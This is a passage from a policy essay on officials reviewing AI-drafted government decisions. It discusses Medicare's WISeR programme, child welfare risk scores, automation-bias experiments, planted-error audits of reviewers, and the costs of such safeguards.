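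Bovens and Zouridis's worry about rigidity applies less to language models. After the Netherlands automated speeding fines in 1990, a prosecutor could no longer reduce a fine on the grounds that a road sign had been missing. A language model can take a missing sign into account if somebody mentions it in the file. But this flexibility also allows more decisions to be automated. Bovens and Zouridis expected software to take over mainly where the law prescribes a fixed result for given facts. A language model can also draft a decision under a standard as open as "good cause", so officials could end up simply approving drafts in cases that older software couldn't handle.

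Bovens and Zouridis suggest that a screen-level bureaucracy may be the worst of their three types of bureaucracy. They cite a 2000 study by Groothuis and Svensson, in which officials made most of their errors where an expert system gave them incomplete support, because they relied on it too heavily. One study of much older software isn't enough to establish that ranking, but it casts doubt on the idea that adding an official's signature always makes an automated decision safer.

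### Medicare's reviewers and Australia's support plans

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss can safely trust a subordinate whose interests are close to hers. The company that runs a language model might profit from refusals, even though the model itself does not. This is a real concern in an arrangement being tested by Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people.

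The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, began in six states in January 2026. Patients there now need advance approval for 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, including steroid injections for back pain. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) describes an Oklahoma farmer who spent 10 hours on the road to get an injection because he learned at his first clinic visit that he needed approval.

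Private companies review the requests, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, invited them to use AI. As Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, each company earns a share of what Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. CMS also built in protections. A human clinician must review every denial, a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and poor quality scores reduce its pay.

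The appeal rule's strength depends on how willing patients are to appeal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company earns $200 for denying a $2,000 procedure, and one in ten patients with a wrong denial appeals and wins. The company would still earn $180 on average from each wrong denial, before any cut for poor quality.

The clinician's review protects patients better if she examines the medical records and reaches her own view. If she instead gets a proposed denial with persuasive reasons and has a few minutes to approve it, she is in much the same position as Haddow.

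The programme's rules require a human to review every denial. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, nevertheless concluded that the document that launched the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority for certain Medicare reimbursement claims" to the companies. It also concluded that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress before it took effect.

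The programme has started badly, but the public evidence is more about administration than judgment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued to obtain the government's records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) finds widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients, in about 1,000 pages of them. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) added more than 800 pages in October.

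CMS confronted four of the six companies in letters from early 2026. It told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, when the limit was three. It told the Washington contractor that it had seen "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the programme's guidance. Only the Washington complaint is about how a company decided cases, and Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. Two of the companies mostly blamed a rushed start.

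WISeR is due to run until the end of 2031. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a proposal to repeal it. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it a month earlier, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the programme going expires on 11 December 2026, so Congress could still end the programme in the next spending law.

Australia has planned to go further with its National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support. Guardian Australia reported in December 2025 that a computer would generate support plans from an assessment of people's needs, and that staff would have no discretion to change them. Staff would then lose their formal authority too, so they would not be ratifying anything. Such a system could treat people with unusual needs harshly, but it would be clear that the designers of the assessment and formula were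 responsible for the result. Their responsibility is much easier to miss when an official signs drafts she hardly ever changes.

### Manuals, supervisors and central control

Caseworkers never had full discretion. In the old Dutch grants department, superiors had to sign off on decisions. Municipal welfare offices used to have a lawyer check caseworkers' decisions before they took effect, and many agencies had policy rules on how to use discretion. A prompt instructing a model to look for a written complaint resembles a line in a manual instructing Haddow to do the same.

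But Haddow can read the manual. She knows when she is applying it, and she can tell her manager that a rule makes no sense for warehouse workers. When the same rule is in a prompt, she sees only a finding that Pruett didn't raise the problem. She may take this as a fact about Pruett, though it depends partly on a rule about what counts as raising it. An agency could reduce this difference by showing referees the prompt and including in each draft the reading of the law that the model applied.

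There is also a good case for giving the centre more control. Voters didn't choose the official who thought girls could sew their own clothes, and two students with the same income shouldn't get different grants because one came by car. If senior officials write the prompt and answer to the legislature for it, authority moves to people who arguably should already have had it. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in which the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems fully supported the decision-making.

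Central control also makes mistakes easier to correct. If the agency's old reading of "raised the problem" had been more generous than the law allows, the change to the prompt would have corrected 350 decisions a year without retraining 20 referees. If the new reading was the mistake, the change would have wronged 350 people just as quickly. In both cases the agency can be held to account only if it records who changed the prompt, why, and how many drafts came out differently. Bovens and Zouridis would go further and have parliament or an audit office review such systems, and give citizens a way to point out circumstances that the software doesn't handle.

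### Child welfare workers who disregard a score

All of this assumes that officials usually follow the machine, but some don't. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of child abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. For a randomly chosen subset of the reports, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to be removed from home within two years.

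The teams discussed each report before looking at the score. When the score matched their view, they accepted it without question. They found scores in the middle of the scale useless, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted them, they usually explained it away, saying that it gave too much weight to a family's history or that the software didn't take the new report into account. The second point was correct, since the score used only past records.

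Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, the team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered some cuts that nobody could rule out as a sign of abuse. The researchers also found no significant relationship between the scores and the teams' decisions. Even if the teams ignored the scores, one might expect them to investigate more often when the predicted risk was higher, so they were either judging something different from long-term risk or missing some of it. Disregarding the scores kept authority with the caseworkers, but it may not have been good for every child.

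This is strong evidence that officials don't automatically defer to a machine's output, but it is weaker evidence about Haddow. The caseworkers had reached a view as a group before the score appeared, so *E* was already close to 1. They had about 12 minutes on average for each report, and rejecting the score took no extra work. Haddow works alone, sees a finished letter, and may need 45 minutes to reverse it. The recordings also come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew researchers were watching.

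Even in Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision "because of the score". If managers start asking caseworkers to justify every departure from the model's output, caseworkers could lose real authority even if the software stays the same.

### Who gets the blame

Real authority can move to designers while the blame stays with the person who signs. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares that person to the part of a car built to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. In an accident involving an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the system's reputation.

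Her main examples come from outside government offices. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of how much cooling water was in a crucial tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also put up with a clogged pipe for weeks because they didn't want to shut the reactor down.

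In discussing the 2009 Air France crash, Elish finds a similar problem in how regulators certify autopilots. Under the certification rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilots a specified amount of time to take over. If they then fail, the failure counts as theirs alone. An agency could unintentionally put its referees in the same position. If the drafting tool's specification includes a referee's check of every draft, then any false finding that reaches a claimant is by definition the referee's mistake.

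Operators don't always take the blame when a machine fails. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could have learned of the fault only from patients who said they were in pain, and investigators had spent months studying the causes before the story came out.

Haddow falls somewhere between these cases. Unlike the technicians, she could have found the mistake by opening the photograph, so she bears some responsibility. But if she had twenty minutes for the whole appeal, the manager who set her target shares that responsibility, and so does whoever decided that the software needn't read photographs. Elish writes about how the public assigns blame after well-known accidents, not about legal liability. Pruett's loss of his benefit is unlikely to get much press coverage, so Haddow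 is more likely to face blame in a performance review after a court has overturned her decision.

To divide responsibility fairly at that point, her agency would need to know which version of the prompt and model produced the draft, which documents she opened, and how many cases she had to finish that day, in addition to whose name is on the letter.

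## Which safeguards make reviewers catch more errors

Pruett would be better off if Haddow caught the false finding before she signed, because working out whom to blame afterwards won't get him his benefit. Researchers have tested several ways to make reviewers more likely to catch such errors. Most participants were students or volunteers, and none were officials signing real decisions.

### Asking for written reasons

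An agency could require Haddow to give a reason before she accepts a finding. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this in a data science course at an American university. Students wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1, on the researchers' instructions, suggested four sound changes and four flawed ones, including one that cited an invented theory with fictitious references. One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, while another 64 also had to write a brief reason for every choice.

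| | Click only | Click and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, among students who didn't accept all eight | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |

The small rise for sound suggestions could be chance, but students showed no sign of having become more suspicious of everything. Another 62 students could accept the whole list at once, and 32% did, about the same share as among those who had to click eight times. So splitting a draft into separate approvals would probably add clicks for Haddow without making reviewers check more carefully. We can't tell from the experiment whether giving a reason helped in itself or only because it took longer.

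Many of the reasons were thin. Students accepted flawed suggestions as "reasonable" or "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed one as "Not really necessary". Only 14 of those who rejected the invented theory mentioned a factual problem with it. Another 18 rejected it solely because it didn't suit their own argument. If an agency adds a box marked "Why do you agree?", it will get many answers like "consistent with the record". Haddow would at least have to check the file to answer a question such as "Which documents show whether the claimant raised the problem?" Tao and colleagues recommend more specific prompts like this but haven't tested them.

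The students had to justify acceptances as well as rejections, unlike Home Office staff using IPIC, who have to explain only rejections.

Writing a reason took about 22 seconds per suggestion. Because half of the suggestions in the experiment were flawed, this came to roughly three minutes for each flawed suggestion that a student avoided. If the effect stayed the same but only 10% of suggestions were flawed, avoiding one would take about 15 minutes. At 2% it would take about 76 minutes, which is still worthwhile if the error could send someone back to persecution.

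### Deciding before seeing the draft

Haddow could also reach her own view before the draft appears. In Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), *To Trust or to Think*, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times in four. Some participants saw its advice immediately. Others saw it only after deciding for themselves, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

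| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice delayed or on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Delaying or withholding the AI's advice made people less likely to follow it when it was wrong, but they still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, they were right on about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw its advice immediately. If that drop is real, the same measures could do more harm than good with drafts that are right 98% of the time.

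The three ways of holding back the advice worked about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people decide first over making them wait briefly. The benefit was clearer among people who enjoy demanding mental work. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three measures of this type failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* notes that some studies have found such measures can make automation bias worse.

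Radiologists in Milan tested the order more directly. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms first without AI, then with an AI's ratings, and then with both the ratings and heatmaps showing which parts of the image the AI relied on. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the ratings by one category.

| Radiologists led astray by a shifted rating | Rating shown first | Rating shown after their own decision |
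|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 65 of 180 (36%) | 61 of 180 (34%) |
| Rating and heatmap | 32 of 180 (18%) | 31 of 180 (17%) |

Whether radiologists decided before or after seeing the AI's rating made almost no difference. The two columns don't measure quite the same thing, though, because a radiologist who decided first could be misled only by giving up a correct answer. The heatmaps roughly halved both rates, but that round came last and used the same mammograms, so practice may have helped. The heatmaps may also have revealed which ratings had been shifted, if they still reflected the AI's original reading.

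This evidence isn't strong enough to show that deciding first would make Haddow catch more errors. But if she records an outcome and her main reason before opening the draft, the agency has evidence that she judged the case herself, and it can see how often she then switches to the draft's answer. She would have to read the file first, so the draft would save her time only on the writing.

### Linking findings to the file

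Links to the evidence make a draft quicker to check. One tool provides these links for default judgments, which courts can grant when someone sued for a debt never responds. Staff lawyers at the Los Angeles Superior Court spend about four minutes checking each of these cases. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% should have failed outright, for instance because the debt was too old to sue over.

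Their assistant works through a fixed list of legal requirements. For each one, it retrieves the most relevant pages and extracts passages from them. The software then looks for each passage in the filings and discards any it can't find, which guards against invented quotations. After this check, the model marks the requirement as "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and explains why, with links to the passages.

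The researchers tested it on law students, who had 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant took 26% less time on each requirement and were right 5.3 percentage points more often. The published percentages imply these approximate counts, from 204 case reviews in each group:

| | Students alone | Students with the assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
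| Defects missed, out of 89 | 22 | 14 | – |
| Valid items wrongly rejected | 145 | 75 | – |
| All errors, out of 1,428 decisions | 165 | 90 | 105 |

The assistant mainly stopped students from rejecting valid paperwork. They also caught 75 defects instead of 67, but six of the eight additional defects involved the same requirement, that the company not ask for more than it had originally sued for.

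The catch rate here is the share of the assistant's mistakes that students corrected. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of them, but don't state an overall rate. Students ended up with 90 mistakes, only slightly fewer than the roughly 105 they would have had by accepting every recommendation, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. If they corrected just over half of the assistant's mistakes, they must have added nearly 40 of their own.

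No group had the recommendations without the links, so we can't tell how much the links contributed. Some indirect evidence suggests that they help. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Lijo reaches a similar conclusion with the model of checking described earlier. In that model, when 10% of drafts are wrong, halving the time it takes to find an error from five minutes to two and a half cuts the best checking time from about 12 minutes to eight and the share of wrong decisions from 0.85% to 0.42%.

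A fixed list also helps with omissions, because the draft has to address whether Pruett raised the problem. But the links would take Haddow to the garbled line and the supervisor's testimony. Both passages are in the transcript, but neither would lead her to the photograph. The agency could easily fix this by listing every document that the software couldn't read or didn't cite.

### An audit with 100 planted errors

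To know whether these safeguards work in its own office, an agency has to measure the share of errors its reviewers catch. Airports test their screeners in a similar way with threat image projection, software that occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. The software records whether the screener reacts, then reveals that the weapon was a test.

A benefits agency could plant false findings in drafts in the same way. The errors would have to go into drafts for Haddow's own appeals, because she would recognise a closed file from a hearing she hadn't held. Someone would first have to confirm that the file disproves each planted finding. The software would reveal the error as soon as she signed, and block the letter until she had reviewed the original draft.

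Suppose the agency plants 100 errors among 20 referees, five each, and they catch 60. For a catch rate *p* measured on *n* drafts, the usual 95% range is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here that is 60% plus or minus 9.6 points, or about 50% to 70%. The formula assumes that the drafts are independent, but careful referees will tend to catch most of their five errors and careless ones will tend to miss most of theirs. If results from the same referee have a correlation of 0.2, the 100 drafts provide only as much information as 56 independent ones, and the range widens to between 47% and 73%.

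The agency then starts requiring written reasons, repeats the audit and finds a catch rate of 70%. Even if the drafts are independent, the true change could range from a 3-point fall to a 23-point rise. The agency would need about 350 planted errors in each audit to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 60% to 70%. An audit of this size also gives very little information about individuals. A referee who catches three out of five planted errors could have a true catch rate from 15% to 95%, so managers shouldn't use the result in her performance review.

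Catch rates can also differ by type of error. If the drafts contain 50 planted false statements and 50 planted omissions, reviewers might catch 45 of the false statements but only 15 of the omissions. The overall catch rate would still be 60%, but the agency would have a serious problem with omissions.

AI reviewers seem to struggle with omissions too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the other seven were all omissions. An agency could therefore use several models to check each draft before Haddow sees it, but Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which someone would have to deal with.

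Reviewers also have to act on correct warnings. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates software that flags likely mistakes in food-stamp cases for people to correct. Reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target error rate when reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors flagged, and 21 when they corrected all of them. Raising the share of errors the software detected from 60% to 100% helped just as much in the simulation.

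### Independent second decisions

Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram separately and settle disagreements by arbitration. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial that replaced the second radiologist with AI. Cancer detection stayed about the same with half as many independent human reads, but arbitration rose by 38%.

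An agency could use its drafting model this way by having Haddow decide Pruett's appeal without seeing the draft, then having the software compare the two outcomes. In the earlier example, she was right 80% of the time, the drafts were right 90% of the time, and her mistakes were independent of theirs. Haddow and the drafts would therefore disagree in 26% of appeals and both be wrong in 2%. If a second referee settled the disagreements and was right in 90% of them, 4.6% of decisions would be wrong, compared with 10% if Haddow signed every draft.

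The second referee would have to decide about 2,600 of every 10,000 appeals, which is expensive. The figures also depend on Haddow not taking her facts from the model's summary. It would be cheaper to have a second referee decide a small random sample of appeals without seeing the draft or the first decision. That would correct few errors directly, but it could reveal a pattern, such as the model's trouble with photographs.

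### Minimum review times

An agency could also disable the signature button until a draft has been open for, say, ten minutes. The closest evidence is the 30-second wait in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, but participants waited before seeing the advice, when they had nothing to do except think about the answer, while Haddow would already have a finished letter in front of her.

A caseworker could easily satisfy a ten-minute minimum review time without reading anything. If she opened ten drafts and went to lunch, she could sign them all when she got back, and the log would record a full review of each. The software could allow only one open draft at a time, but it still couldn't tell whether she was reading. The rule would also waste her time on an appeal that was plainly six months late. And managers might start treating ten minutes as the normal time for a review, even when the file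 needs an hour.

Setting caseloads that leave reviewers enough time would be more useful, and it can require few extra staff. The Los Angeles court sends up to 30,000 debt cases a year for manual review, which takes up to 2,000 hours at four minutes per case. Allowing ten minutes per case would add up to 3,000 hours, less than two full-time lawyers work in a year.

More time might help reviewers catch many more errors. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none on the requirements that Worledge and colleagues checked, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. Law students working without the assistant caught about eight of 11 such defects, and students with it caught about nine. The students had more time than the court, but they also had fresh training and a checklist, and they knew they were in a study. Still, the difference between the court and the unaided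 students was much larger than the difference the assistant made.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring a human check can make matters worse. He examined 41 such policies and concluded that they depend on oversight that, evidence suggests, people can't reliably provide. Because the policies are supposed to provide a check, they also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems, and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm. Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve the system.

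*From Process to Evidence* finds that New York's official court guidance repeatedly calls for error rates and independent tests that don't exist, and relies instead on training, checklists and careful review. A state bar committee questioned whether people can supervise a tool they don't understand, but still told lawyers to vet tools for reliability. Asked about inaccurate summaries, the Home Office minister similarly said that caseworkers must read all the evidence.

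Unaided officials make mistakes too. The Los Angeles court approved defective claims without any AI, and it would keep approving them if it had to wait for conclusive evidence about human oversight before using AI. This is a good reason to allow trials, but it doesn't excuse an agency that never measures the share of errors its reviewers catch.

A second reply to Green is that oversight can be improved. Students who had to write reasons accepted fewer flawed suggestions, but they still accepted 41% of them. Green could reasonably say that he wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence before they rely on a human check.

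The signature also has value apart from catching errors. It gives Pruett a named official with the power to change the decision, and a court can ask whether she considered the evidence. Abolishing the requirement could leave him with less protection, but Green's proposal doesn't require that. An agency could keep the signature and stop treating it as proof that the system is safe.

### What the safeguards cost

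Lijo suggests comparing the time a tool saves with the additional errors that get through. If it saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if an error is less harmful than losing 600 minutes of work (18 ÷ 0.03). For a fair count, the person checking work done with and without the tool must not know which is which.

Suppose an agency decides 10,000 appeals a year, and drafts save its referees the hour they used to spend writing each decision. That is 10,000 hours. The safeguards might use up this much of it:

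| Safeguard | Time needed | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the draft's facts and rules | 21 minutes per appeal | 3,500 |
| Recording a decision before seeing the draft | 3 minutes per appeal | 500 |
| Written reasons for five findings | 22 seconds each | 306 |
| 100 planted errors | 90 minutes each | 150 |
| Second decisions on 5% of appeals | 90 minutes each | 750 |
| Total | | 5,206 |

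The agency keeps a little under half of the time saved, or about 29 minutes per appeal. (Training costs extra, and the researchers who ran the JudgeGPT trial didn't measure whether theirs helped judges catch errors.)

If 10% of drafts are wrong and reviewers with these safeguards catch 60% of the errors, the agency avoids 600 wrong decisions a year compared with signing every draft unread. Preventing each wrong decision takes just under nine hours of staff time. If only 2% of drafts are wrong and the catch rate stays at 60%, it takes about 43 hours. An agency could reasonably refuse to spend that long correcting a small overpayment, but refusing would be hard to defend in asylum cases.

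The safeguards also require a target that leaves Haddow time to use them. The agency could raise her target from 700 appeals a year to about 866 with all of them in place. At the 1,167 considered earlier, she would have no time for any of them.
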